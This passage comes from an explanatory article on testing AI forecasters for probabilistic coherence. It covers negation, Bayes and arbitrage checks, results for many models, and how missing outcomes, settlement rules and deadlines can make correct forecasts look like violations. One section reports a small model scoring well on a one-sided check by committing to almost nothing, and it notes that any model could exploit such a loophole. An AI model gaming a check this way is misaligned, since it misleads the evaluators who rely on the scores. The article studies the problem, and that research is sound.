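| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did far better than its predecessor on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated checks might keep exposing errors after models learn to pass simple ones. But part of the gap between GPT-4's rates of strong violations on negation (10.9%) and Bayes' rule (58.8%) comes from the scoring. A negation pair counts as a strong violation when its total differs from 100% by more than 20 percentage points. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 4 points is enough (√0.04 = 0.2).

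The researchers also looked for a prompt that would make the models more consistent. They told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question first and then answer both. Its strong negation violations fell from 19 pairs to 5, or from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 and its Bayes violations from 30 to 35. Those increases are small enough to be chance, but the prompt clearly didn't reduce violations on the other checks.

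Paleka and colleagues also found frequent violations in the next generation of models. They published full results for OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The next table shows how often its forecasts reached the arbitrage threshold of 0.01 on questions from forecasting sites and questions written from news articles.

| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
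|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| And | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 48% |
| And-or | 65% | 57% |
| But | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 54% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% |

The consequence and "and" checks had the lowest failure rates, probably because they accept a range of answers. On negation, o1-mini's average score was 0.07 to 0.08, about what forecasts of 0.50 for an event and 0.75 for its negation would score, so many of its violations were not small. These figures don't show that o1-mini was less consistent than GPT-4, because the arbitrage metric has a lower threshold for a violation. Near the middle of the scale, it flags a negation pair whose total is 10 percentage points away from 100%, half the gap that Fluri and colleagues required.

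More recent models rarely break the simplest rules. *OptimismBench*, a July 2026 study of bias in forecasts, tested whether models give a conjunction a higher probability than one of its parts. In English, it found no such violations for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, a rate of 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. But the same five models got the order wrong 28% to 33% of the time on "dose-response" questions, where the forecast should rise or fall steadily as some factor increases.

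### Fifteen models on the same stocks

Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models in September 2026, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model the 14 questions about a stock's next-day return for 100 combinations of stock and date in late 2025. The guaranteed profit per unit of bets varied almost a hundredfold, from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2.

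This profit is also the largest adjustment that any answer needs to make the answers coherent. GPT-OSS-120B was therefore only 0.2 percentage points away from coherence on average, which hardly any user would notice. The Mistral model was 20 points away, nearly as far as a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything (25 points).

The models varied much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence but only 32 in accuracy. This is partly because nobody can predict much about tomorrow's return on a stock. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the curve would score about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. The models' accuracy might differ more on a subject where knowledge helps more.

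GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days. To rule out an effect of the number of questions, Andrews and Sarkar also compared question sets of equal size. In the "linked" sets, the probabilities for some two-stock questions had to add up to the probability for a single-stock question, which gave the model one more equation to satisfy. The linked sets scored about 0.001 higher than the others, and a similar experiment with two days gave a difference of 0.002.

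The same model's score also rose to between 0.007 and 0.008, about four times the usual level, when the researchers asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead. They told the model to assume the stock would still be listed, so the four ranges covered every possible return.

### How the method of asking changes the result

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt instead of separate sessions, the incoherence almost vanished, falling to about the level rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made the answers less coherent than asking about each event alone. The model could evidently apply the rules when it saw all the related questions, but someone with a single question usually won't include the other 13.

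The forecasts were more coherent when the prompt included a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when it included instructions to count those returns and start from the resulting frequencies. Naming the company made the forecasts slightly less coherent, and adding a news headline about it made them much less coherent.

Irrelevant remarks could increase incoherence about tenfold. The researchers added notes from an imaginary user, who mentioned, for example, having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%. The largest increases came from a user who felt optimistic about the stock and from one who knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. A model could reasonably treat the user's optimism as weak evidence about the stock and still remain coherent, because the same note accompanied all 14 questions.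 A 70% anchor would cause violations if it pulled every answer toward 70%, because the probabilities of an event and its complement would then add up to more than 100%.

Random variation had little effect in these experiments. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs improved coherence only modestly.

Asking questions together probably explains much of the near-perfect consistency that *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reported for Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses events from the prediction market Kalshi. Where exactly one of several outcomes could happen, each of 21 models gave probabilities that added up to about 1 in at least 99.3% of cases. For nested outcomes, such as bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000, the share of neighboring outcomes whose probabilities were in the right order ranged from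 90.1% for Grok-3-Mini to 99.9% for GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

Models in Prophet Arena see a list of an event's possible outcomes and give all the probabilities in one reply. The prompt also includes current market prices, which traders keep roughly consistent, so a model could pass largely by copying them. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would do on separate questions. Even with this help, GPT-4o and o3-mini each put about 7% of the nested pairs in the wrong order.

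Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with a news search tool, in conditions closer to ordinary use. They asked it 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a negation, a set of rival outcomes covering the remaining possibilities, and a chain of nested events. The forecaster answered every question separately. The probabilities of an event and its negation should sum to 100%, but the squared gap averaged 0.047, which means a typical pair was off by about 22 percentage points. For sets of three or more rival outcomes, the squared gap averaged 0.224, a typical error of about 47 points.

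Averaging ten runs of this forecaster cut the combined violations for negations and rival outcomes by 42%, and those for nested events by 53%. Noise therefore mattered much more here than in the stock experiments, where the prompt contained all the evidence. Some of the gaps could also come from differences in the articles the searches found, but Yuan and colleagues did not measure how many.

A model's score also depends on how researchers extract the probability. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares two methods for Qwen3.8-27B on pairs of opposite statements. The first calculates the probability from the likelihoods that the model assigns to the first token, or word fragment, of its reply. The second asks the model to state a number. The average violation was 0.293 with the first method and 0.122 with the second. The probabilities in each pair should sum to 1, but the average sum was about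 0.74 with the first method and 1.05 with the second, so a correction that suited one method would increase the other's error.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

If they do, a tester could use consistency to estimate accuracy before any outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues examined this by correlating each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy worsened in exact proportion as violations grew, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. These are some of the results for the arbitrage metric:

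| Check | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check was the best indicator of accuracy. The negation check did not help identify the more accurate forecasters on the news questions, where those with larger violations tended to be slightly more accurate. One possible reason is that uninformed answers of 0.5 pass the negation check but fail the conditional one.

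Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested only a limited selection of forecasters, built on eight models, and that better models may be better at both forecasting and coherence. They also correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam. The correlations were 0.55 for the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, not far below those for the ten checks combined. The conditional check's correlation of 0.92 was clearly higher than the exam's, but it was the best of ten checks on a small sample and would probably shrink with new forecasters.

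Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer match across their 15 models, with a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings by coherence and by accuracy. Some of this correlation may follow from how the Brier score is calculated. Missing the true probability by 14 percentage points adds about 0.02 to a forecast's expected Brier score (0.14² ≈ 0.02), as much as the gap between their most and least accurate models. Where knowledge improves accuracy so little, the errors that make a model incoherent could account for most of the differences in accuracy. Several of the models were also trained on data from after the forecast dates, which may have distorted their Brier scores.

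Consistency can also help to identify individual answers that are likely to be wrong. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven models short sets of invented records and asked questions whose correct probabilities he had calculated. In one example, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The model sees how often each source has been right in the past and must estimate the chance of closure. In separate queries, it also estimates the chance that one particular source is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers satisfy the expected-evidence rule:

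0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

In all seven models, larger violations of this rule were associated with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Direct answers with large violations had two to five times the average error of those with small ones. This is partly inevitable, since at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. Which answer was further off depended on the model. When the violation was large, the weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

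The most coherent models in this test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Longer reasoning didn't help. DeepSeek V4-Pro used more than 30 times as much reasoning text per answer as either of them and was less coherent. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate inconsistency that depended on the wording from inconsistency that persisted across wordings. He detected the persistent kind, which averaging over different wordings would not remove, in four models. One of these was GPT-6.1 Sol, where it was small.

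Training a model to forecast can make it more consistent overall but less consistent on some checks. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reports that such training reduced a small model's arbitrage violations by 15% overall but increased its negation violations by 46%.

### How many violations are real errors?

None of these studies measured what share of the flagged answers was justified, but their designs give some indication. Potash supplied the same records with every related question, and Andrews and Sarkar did the same with past returns. Both also knew exactly how their questions were related, and no answer could affect an outcome. Almost any violation they found, apart from rounding, must therefore be an error or noise in the model. However, most subjects people want forecasts about are much less tidy than invented records and stock returns.

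Fluri and colleagues and Paleka and colleagues tested models that answered without searching for news, so different articles can't explain the models' violations. However, many of the questions came from a language model, and some may not have had the intended logical relation despite the researchers' filters. Yuan and colleagues' forecaster used search, so its answers to related questions may also have rested on different evidence. Some of the violations in these three studies could therefore be justified, but nobody has estimated how many.

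A result from outside forecasting shows how a check can count justified answers as failures. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) used factual questions that take two steps, such as where the director of a certain film was born. Their benchmark, CoherenceBench, compares a model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second step alone, when it is given the correct answer to the first. They measured confidence by asking Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking each question 16 times and taking the share of replies that gave its most common answer. The model was less confident on the second step alone, the supposedly easier question, 31% of the time.

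Matta and colleagues treat this as a violation of the rules of probability, but confidence can fall without breaking any rule. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Smith directed a film and certain that Smith was born in Leeds. If the tester then says that Jones directed it, and the model's best guess at Jones's birthplace has only 40% confidence, its confidence in its answer for the director's birthplace falls from at least 90% to 40%. The drop is justified because the new information rules out Smith. The expected-evidence rule constrains the model's confidence in a particular answer, such as Leeds, only on average over the names it might be given. It doesn't require confidence to rise whenever the tester supplies a fact. Some of the 31% could be cases like this, and others could be noise from using only 16 replies.

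A low violation rate can mislead too. When Matta and colleagues prompted the model to state its confidence in each answer instead, the rate fell to 4.9%, but almost all the stated confidences were close to 1.0. A forecaster that gives 1.0 for both questions can't be less confident about the easier one.

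## Outcomes that the questions leave out

Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that its sponsor may withdraw before the final vote. A forecaster gives the bill a 0.55 chance of passing, a 0.35 chance of losing the vote and a 0.10 chance of being withdrawn, and all three numbers are right. A tester who forgets about withdrawal asks "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill be voted down?" and expects the answers to sum to 1, but they sum to 0.90.

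The arbitrage metric for this pair is about 0.0105, just over its threshold of 0.01, and the frequentist metric is 0.145, over its threshold of 0.129. Both metrics therefore flag a forecaster who has made no mistake.

The trader's profit is guaranteed only if there is a vote. The trader raises the price of "pass" from 0.55 to about 0.60 and the price of "voted down" from 0.35 to about 0.40, and makes one cent whichever way the vote goes. If the sponsor withdraws the bill, both questions resolve no and the trader loses about 20 cents. At the forecaster's own probabilities, the trade loses a cent on average.

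The two questions cannot both resolve yes, but both resolve no if the bill is withdrawn. A real negation, "Will the bill fail to pass?", would resolve yes in that case. The forecaster would answer 0.45 to it and pass the check.

The omitted outcome can be much less likely than 10% and still trigger a flag. If the bill has a 0.96 chance of passing, a 0.01 chance of losing the vote and a 0.03 chance of withdrawal, the metric is again just over 0.01.

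### How the settlement rule changes the right answer

The correct sum depends on what happens to the two questions if the sponsor withdraws the bill. In the table, each answer is the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if its question resolves yes.

| If the sponsor withdraws the bill | Pass | Voted down | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions resolve no | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| All bets are void and buyers get refunds | 0.611 | 0.389 | 1 |
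| Every ticket pays half | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

With refunds, the ticket works like a conditional question because the bet counts only if there is a vote, which has probability 0.90. The fair price of "pass" is therefore 0.55 / 0.90 = 0.611. With half payouts, the ticket is worth 1 with probability 0.55 and 0.5 with probability 0.10, so its fair price is 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60.

The numbers are the same if the forecaster wants the best expected Brier score instead of a fair price. The best answer for "pass" is 0.55 if the scorer codes a withdrawn bill as 0, 0.60 if the scorer codes it as 0.5, and 0.611 if the scorer drops the question.

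Whether a pair of answers is right can therefore depend on what the tester asks for. If the tester asks for fair prices and promises refunds when a withdrawal voids the bets, 0.55 and 0.35 are both too low, and the check is right to flag them. If the tester asks how likely each question is to resolve yes, 0.55 and 0.35 are correct, even though a withdrawal would void the bets. The tester has to make clear in the prompt which number they want.

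Real exchanges have also used a fourth rule. Kalshi ran a market on whether Ali Khamenei would leave office as Iran's Supreme Leader. US and Israeli airstrikes killed him in February 2026. According to *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*, Kalshi's terms said that if a leader left office solely by dying, the market would settle at the last price before the death. The Defiant gives that price as 39.5%, so a "yes" ticket paid 39.5 cents on the dollar. WYSU (2026) reported that Kalshi's chief executive said the company writes its rules to stop people from profiting from death. Some traders sued, arguing that Kalshi did not adequately disclose the exception until after news of the death had spread, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi Sued Over Death Carveout in Iran Leader Prediction Market* (2026).

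In the bill example, settling at the last price gives the same answers as a refund if the price holds steady until the withdrawal. The fair price q must satisfy q = 0.55 + 0.10q, which again gives 0.611. Under Kalshi's rule, then, the 39.5% was best read as the chance that Khamenei would leave office, given that he did not die in it. Someone who read only the market's title would have taken it for the chance that he would leave for any reason, including death.

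### When nobody lists the winner

Sometimes no question writer thinks of the outcome that occurs. In December 2025, *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" as its Person of the Year. Bets on the choice totalled $55 million on Polymarket and $19 million on Kalshi. The options included Elon Musk, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and "AI", but nobody had anticipated the magazine's exact phrase (Lockwood, 2026, *The limits of prediction markets*).

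A forecaster asked separately about each name listed for *Time*'s Person of the Year should have left some probability for an unlisted winner. Tangermann's *Please Enjoy Laughing at the Prediction Markets, in Full Meltdown* mentions two earlier choices that were not individuals, "US scientists" in 1960 and "you" in 2006. It would have been sensible for the probabilities of the listed names to sum to less than 1, but a tester who took the list as exhaustive would have flagged this as a violation.

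Three platforms dealt with the surprise in three ways:

- Polymarket's rules, reproduced by the tracking site Struct, did not count a group's win as a win for its members, even if they appeared on the cover. The winner was a catch-all option, "another person/thing", as Accrue's *Will another person/thing be TIME's Person of the Year for 2025?* records. A catch-all makes a list exhaustive, though one bettor quoted by Tangermann complained that Polymarket had added it after betting began.
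- Kalshi's contract terms count a person who belongs to the winning group and appears on the cover. Several people could therefore win at once. If *Time* had named no Person of the Year at all, nobody on the list would have won.
- Manifold, where people bet play money, required the payouts to sum to 100%. The market's creator gave 51% to "Other" and about 12% each to Huang, Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, according to Manifold's *Who will be TIME Magazine's 2025 Person of the Year?*

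A ticket on Huang therefore paid in full on Kalshi, paid about 12% on Manifold and, as Lockwood notes, lost on Polymarket. Forecasts should have summed to 1 across Manifold's full list, and across Polymarket's once it included the catch-all. For Kalshi's list, the correct sum could be above or below 1. Manifold's creator suggested afterwards that separate options like Kalshi's might be the only really clean way to run such a market, but said that predicting resolutions that have to sum to 100% was an enjoyable challenge.

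### Why a missing outcome cannot excuse a sum above one

The sum of the probabilities for a set of questions is the expected number that will resolve yes. In the bill example, one question resolves yes with probability 0.90 and neither does with probability 0.10, so the sum is 0.90. A missing outcome adds a case in which no question resolves yes, so it can make the sum less than 1 but not more than 1.

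Betting leads to the same conclusion. In the example of Smith and Jones, the trader who bet against both candidates made the most money if a third one won. Likewise, if the forecaster had answered 0.60 for "pass" and 0.50 for "voted down", a trader who bet against both would make 0.10 if there is a vote and 1.10 if the sponsor withdraws the bill and both questions resolve no. If the bets were refunded on withdrawal instead, the trader would break even.

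Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, studied arbitrage on Polymarket. When the "yes" prices in a market total less than $1, a trader can buy every "yes". When they total more than $1, the trader can buy every "no". They treat both trades as guaranteed profits, because Polymarket designed those markets so that exactly one option settles as true. (In practice, prices may move before the trader finishes buying.) If the options leave out a possible outcome, buying every "yes" loses money when that outcome occurs, but buying every "no" still works as long as two options can't both win.

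Probabilities that sum to more than 1 can be justified if the outcomes overlap. At the end of 2024, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi agreed to share the World Blitz Chess Championship. Before their final, a forecaster who thought there was a 2% chance of a shared title could have given Carlsen 0.70 and Nepomniachtchi 0.32. A shared title would have been hard to foresee, because no players had ever shared an individual world chess title, according to *Carlsen, Nepomniachtchi Agree To Share World Blitz Title, Ju Wins Women's*. Those two numbers would still have been wrong as prices on Polymarket because, as Saguillo and colleagues note, the platform could settle only one of the two players as the winner, although both had won.

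Polymarket has since changed its rules for the *Time* award. Under the 2026 version, also on Struct, several listed people can win together, and Altman would have counted as a winner in 2025. Early prices for the twelve listed options added up to about 234%. The total can exceed 100% because more than one option can win, but 234% would mean that traders expected more than two of the twelve to win. Only about $1,000 had been traded, so careless pricing is a likelier explanation.

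### Writing a list that covers everything

A partition is a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. To write one, a language model has to include every possible outcome without overlap, whereas a negation only requires reversing one statement. Yuan and colleagues used a second language model to judge the questions that Claude Opus 4.7 had written and discard faulty groups.

| Relation | Candidate groups | Rejected by the judge | Share rejected |
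|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,581 | 1 | 0.06% |
| Nested chain | 1,587 | 25 | 1.6% |
| Partition | 404 | 35 | 8.7% |

The paper doesn't report why the judge rejected the 35 partitions, so some may have had overlapping outcomes instead of missing ones. Either way, partitions failed more than 100 times as often as negations.

The judge could also have approved groups that it should have rejected. The researchers reviewed 50 approved groups of each kind by hand and found no errors, but the groups they didn't review could still include some. If a share p of the approved groups were faulty, the chance of drawing 50 good ones in a row would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance is 0.05 when p = 5.82%, so the error rate could be as high as 5.82% at the 95% confidence level. For the 369 approved partitions, that would be about 21 faulty groups.

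Pooling all 150 reviewed groups lowers the bound to 1.98%, but this figure mixes partitions with negations. Negations are much easier to write, so 5.82% is the safer bound for partitions.

Missing outcomes do not account for the large violations that the study found on partitions, where the typical sum was off by about 47 percentage points. Even 21 faulty groups out of 369 would be too few to produce an error of that size. The violations also mostly go in the wrong direction, since missing outcomes would make the sums average less than 1. In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues shrank every forecast toward zero by the same proportion, and the average squared gap for partitions fell from 0.224 to 0.179. A drop this large is mathematically possible only if the sums averaged more than 1 to begin with. Some individual groups with low sums may still have been justified.

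Language models also have trouble recognizing when a list of outcomes is complete. Saguillo and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model the options in 128 Polymarket markets on the 2024 US elections and asked which combinations of true and false were possible. The right answer was always that exactly one option could be true. The model answered in the required format for 124 markets and got 101 of those right. It struggled with long lists, so for later tests the researchers kept the four most heavily traded options in each market and merged the rest into a catch-all, which shortened the lists without leaving out any outcomes.

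Another remedy is to rule out the missing outcome in the question itself. Andrews and Sarkar asked about stock returns years ahead and made every probability conditional on the stock's survival with the clause "Do not assign probability mass to delisting or non-survival."

Suppose a stock has a 20% chance of disappearing within ten years. Without the clause, the probabilities of the four return ranges should sum to 0.80. The clause requires the forecaster to divide each probability by 0.80, so that they sum to 1. This is the same adjustment that changed 0.55 to 0.611 under the refund rule.

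The clause works only if the model follows it. If a model still assigned a 1.5% probability to delisting, its probabilities for "below 0" and "at least 0" would sum to 0.985, which alone would produce an incoherence score of 0.0075. The scores in the experiment were about that size, at 0.0080 for two years, 0.0070 for five and 0.0077 for ten. But the risk of delisting grows with time, so if the model had been ignoring the clause, its scores should probably have risen too.

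### Low sums that have nothing to do with missing outcomes

Penalizing only sums above 1 would protect the forecaster in the bill example, since a missing outcome can only lower a sum. But it would also give a perfect score to a forecaster who answers 0 to every question.

*Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) reports a model that scores well because of this loophole. Mohammad and Hasan gave four small language models 204 logic problems, each with a conclusion and its negation, and calculated a probability for each statement from the model's likelihoods for "yes" and "no". The check penalized a model only when the two probabilities added up to more than 1. Qwen2.5-3B had the smallest average violation, 0.025, but its two probabilities added up to only 0.115 on average. It favored one side clearly enough to count as an answer in 7.4% of cases.

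Some low sums were appropriate in this test because the premises of some problems neither prove nor disprove the conclusion, which is a real third outcome, like the withdrawn bill. A model that solved the problems correctly would have given low sums mainly in those cases. Qwen2.5-3B gave no clear answer for 96.8% of them, but also for 93.8% of true conclusions and 91.9% of false ones, so its low sums barely depended on whether a third outcome was possible. Much larger models may not behave this way, but any model could exploit a one-sided check.

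With forecasts, the tester can ask about the missing outcome directly. The forecaster in the bill example would give withdrawal 0.10, and the three answers would sum to 1. A forecaster that lowers every number to avoid committing itself might answer 0.40, 0.25 and 0.07. These sum to 0.72, and no outcome is left to account for the other 0.28.

A low sum over a complete list can be legitimate if the numbers are lower bounds. In the theory of imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley developed in detail, a forecaster with little evidence may give an event a range instead of a single probability. The lower end is the most the forecaster would pay for a ticket on the event, and the upper end is the least they would sell one for.

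For example, a forecaster might say that the bill has at least a 0.50 chance of passing and at least a 0.40 chance of not passing, with withdrawal counted as not passing. These bounds put the chance of passing between 0.50 and 0.60. The lower bounds sum to 0.90, but a trader can't profit by buying both tickets for 0.90, because the forecaster would buy at those prices but sell only for at least 0.60 and 0.50, respectively.

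Lower bounds that sum to more than 1 are still a mistake. With bounds of 0.60 and 0.50, the forecaster would pay 1.10 for two tickets that together pay exactly 1.

Both consistency metrics and the linear program assume that the forecaster would buy and sell at the same price, so they would wrongly flag honest lower bounds as incoherent. This doesn't justify the violations in these studies, because the researchers asked for probabilities, not bounds. A tester who does ask for bounds should also check how wide the ranges are, because a forecaster that gives every event a range from 0 to 1 is never incoherent, but its forecasts are useless.

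## Questions with different resolution rules or deadlines

Two questions with matching titles may have different resolution rules. Paleka and colleagues give an example from Metaculus titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?", but its resolution criteria count any landing "on or before December 31, 2030". A landing in the summer of 2030 would therefore meet the criteria even though it missed the deadline in the title.

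Suppose a question is titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" but its criteria also count a landing during 2030. A forecaster who gives a 0.05 chance to a landing before 2030 and a 0.06 chance to a first landing during 2030 should answer 0.11. A tester who writes the negation from the title alone would ask "Will SpaceX fail to land people on Mars before 2030?", and the forecaster should answer 0.95. The two answers add up to 1.06, and the arbitrage metric is 0.013, above its threshold of 0.01. The sum can exceed 1 because both questions resolve yes if the first landing happens in 2030. If the tester wrote the negation from the criteria, the forecaster would answer 0.89 and pass the check.

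A mismatch between two resolution rules can justify a violation no larger than the probability that they give different results. For Mars, that probability is likely tiny, because a crew is unlikely to arrive during 2030. Efficient launch opportunities come about every 26 months, and the nearest ones fall around the start of 2029 and in early 2031.

The Metaculus question *Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?* (Greg, 2016) closes on December 31, 2029, and forecasters there gave it a 0.1% chance. A Manifold question, *Which space agencies or private companies will successfully land humans on Mars* "by 2030", counts landings until the end of 2030, and traders gave SpaceX 13%. The extra year explains almost none of that gap. More likely, two different crowds disagreed, one of them betting play money.

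### Titles that differ from the rules

Mismatches can also arise when a question's resolution criteria are stricter than its title. Another of Paleka and colleagues' examples is titled "Will Russia launch a manned mission to the Moon before 2030?", but its criteria require the crew to land and return safely. A mission that only orbited the Moon would satisfy the title but not the criteria.

The word "successfully" causes similar trouble. The crypto wallet Solflare has a market titled *Will SpaceX land anything successfully on Mars before 2030?*, but its rule requires only that SpaceX "lands anything on Mars". By contrast, Manifold's *Will SpaceX successfully land Starship on Mars before January 1st 2030?* requires that the rocket not explode on impact and that most of its payload survive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.10 chance to an intact landing and a 0.15 chance to a ship that reaches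 the surface and explodes. The forecaster should answer 0.10 if wreckage doesn't count as a landing and 0.25 if it does. Definitions can change an estimate even more than this. One Astral Codex Ten reader's estimates ranged from about 80% down to 5%, depending on what would count as an AI-created song.

Sometimes a question's resolution criteria contradict each other. One question that a language model wrote for Paleka and colleagues asks whether India will report a successful winter season for wheat and rapeseed. The criteria first describe success as yields at or above the five-year average, then define it as production at least 5% above that average. If yields and production were both 2% above average, the question would resolve yes under the first criterion and no under the second. The model then adapted the question to wheat and sugarcane in Pakistan and kept the contradiction.

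Paleka and colleagues use GPT-4o to discard questions whose title and body disagree, and to reject negations that don't reverse the original criteria. These are the right checks, though their printed examples show how easily mismatches arise. The forecaster also needs to see the full rules. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that builds AI forecasting agents, advises users to give the forecaster the criteria word for word.

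### Combining two deadlines

Suppose a tester asks a forecaster how likely it is that a legislature will pass a law before 2027, and how likely it is that a treaty will take effect before 2029. The forecaster answers 0.30 for the law and 0.60 for the treaty. The tester then asks how likely it is that both will happen before 2029, and the forecaster answers 0.40. The "and" check flags these answers, with an arbitrage score of 0.011, because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone.

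The forecaster may have made no mistake, because the combined question gives the law two more years. The table shows one set of beliefs that would produce these answers.

| When the law passes | Probability | Probability that the treaty also takes effect before 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| In 2027 or 2028 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Total before 2029 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The trader's supposedly safe profit comes from raising the price of the law question and lowering the price of the "both" question until they meet at about 0.35. But if the law passes in 2028 and the treaty also takes effect in time, the law question resolves no, the "both" question resolves yes, and the trader loses about 21 cents. To test the conjunction properly, the tester should ask about "the law before 2027 and the treaty before 2029", to which this forecaster would assign a probability of 0.22.

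An "or" question with the later deadline has the same problem. The chance that at least one of the two happens before 2029 is 0.55 + 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.75. By the and-or rule, "both" and "at least one" should add up to the sum of the two original forecasts, 0.30 + 0.60 = 0.90, but they add up to 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15. The excess of 0.25 is the chance that the law passes in the two extra years. A later deadline can only make "both" or "at least one" more likely, so it can't justify a combined forecast that is too low.

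Paleka and colleagues' program dates a combined question by the later deadline, but it stores that date separately, and the forecaster receives only the title and body. The forecaster therefore gets both deadlines only if GPT-4o keeps them when it writes the text. GPT-4o is instructed to keep every relevant detail in "or" questions, which should preserve both deadlines, and Paleka and colleagues describe the prompts for the other checks as similar. Their printed "and" example can't show whether this works, because both parts have the same deadline, January 1, 2028. They also don't report how often GPT-4o merged two different deadlines.

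In the tests with known outcomes, any such error in a merged deadline could have added at most two months, because the news questions all resolved in July or August 2024. But one extra month could double the time for an event that originally had a month to happen.

The stored dates can also be wrong. The Moon question's criteria require success before January 1, 2030, but its stored resolution date is December 31, 2030. A program that copied this date into a combined question would give Russia an extra year to succeed.

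### Quantities that should only rise or fall

Deadlines also matter when a tester asks about the same quantity at several dates. Fluri and colleagues did this with sports records, the number of people who had accomplished a feat, and the total number of times something had happened. The men's 100 meters world record, for example, can't get slower over time, so a model shouldn't forecast a slower record for a later year than for an earlier one.

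A small change in wording can remove this constraint. The number of new medicines that the US drug regulator will have approved *by* 2032 can't be lower than the number by 2028, but the number it approves *in* 2032 can easily be lower than the number in 2028. The chance that a politician will have held an office *before* a given date can't fall as the date moves later, but the chance of holding it *on* that date can go up or down. Donald Trump was president on January 1, 2021, was not on January 1, 2023, and was again on January 1, 2026. The constraint can also be reversed. Polymarket asked, "Will Assad remain President of Syria through 2024?" A later end date for that question could lower the correct probability but not raise it.

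More rarely, a sports record gets worse because officials annul a result. After Ben Johnson admitted taking steroids, athletics officials annulled his 1987 time of 9.83 seconds, and the 100-meter record went back up to 9.92. They also annulled Tim Montgomery's 9.78 from 2002, but by then Asafa Powell had run 9.77, so the current record did not change. Counts can also fall. In their sample prompt, Fluri and colleagues told their models that about 44 people had climbed all 14 of the world's 8,000-meter peaks by 2021. That number would fall if record keepers decided that some of those climbers had stopped short of a true summit.

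These exceptions do not excuse the disordered forecasts that Fluri and colleagues found. They asked for one best estimate for each of five years between 2025 and 2040, and scored the answers as

violation = (1 − ρ) / 2,

where ρ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the correct order. It is 1 when the order is perfect and −1 when it is fully reversed. If one pair of neighboring years is in the wrong order, ρ is 0.9 and the score is only 0.05. Swapping the forecasts for the first and third years gives exactly 0.2, which is still not enough, because a strong violation must exceed 0.2.

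The actual record time could fall in 2028 and rise again by 2032 if the new record were annulled. But a forecaster who answers all five questions on the same day doesn't know that this will happen. To give a slower median time for 2032 than for 2028, the forecaster would have to think an annulment between those years more likely than a new record. That might be reasonable if the current record holder had just failed a drug test. Otherwise the possibility of an annulment has a negligible effect on the forecast. A 2% chance of reverting to a time 0.10 seconds slower raises the average forecast by only 0.002 seconds.

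Some low scores on this test may also be harmless because they come only from tied forecasts. If a model predicts the same record for four years and a slightly faster one for the fifth, its forecasts never move in the wrong direction, but under the usual treatment of ties ρ is about 0.71 and the score is 0.15. Five correctly ordered forecasts that are not all equal can't score worse than that, so such ties can raise the average score but can't produce a strong violation.

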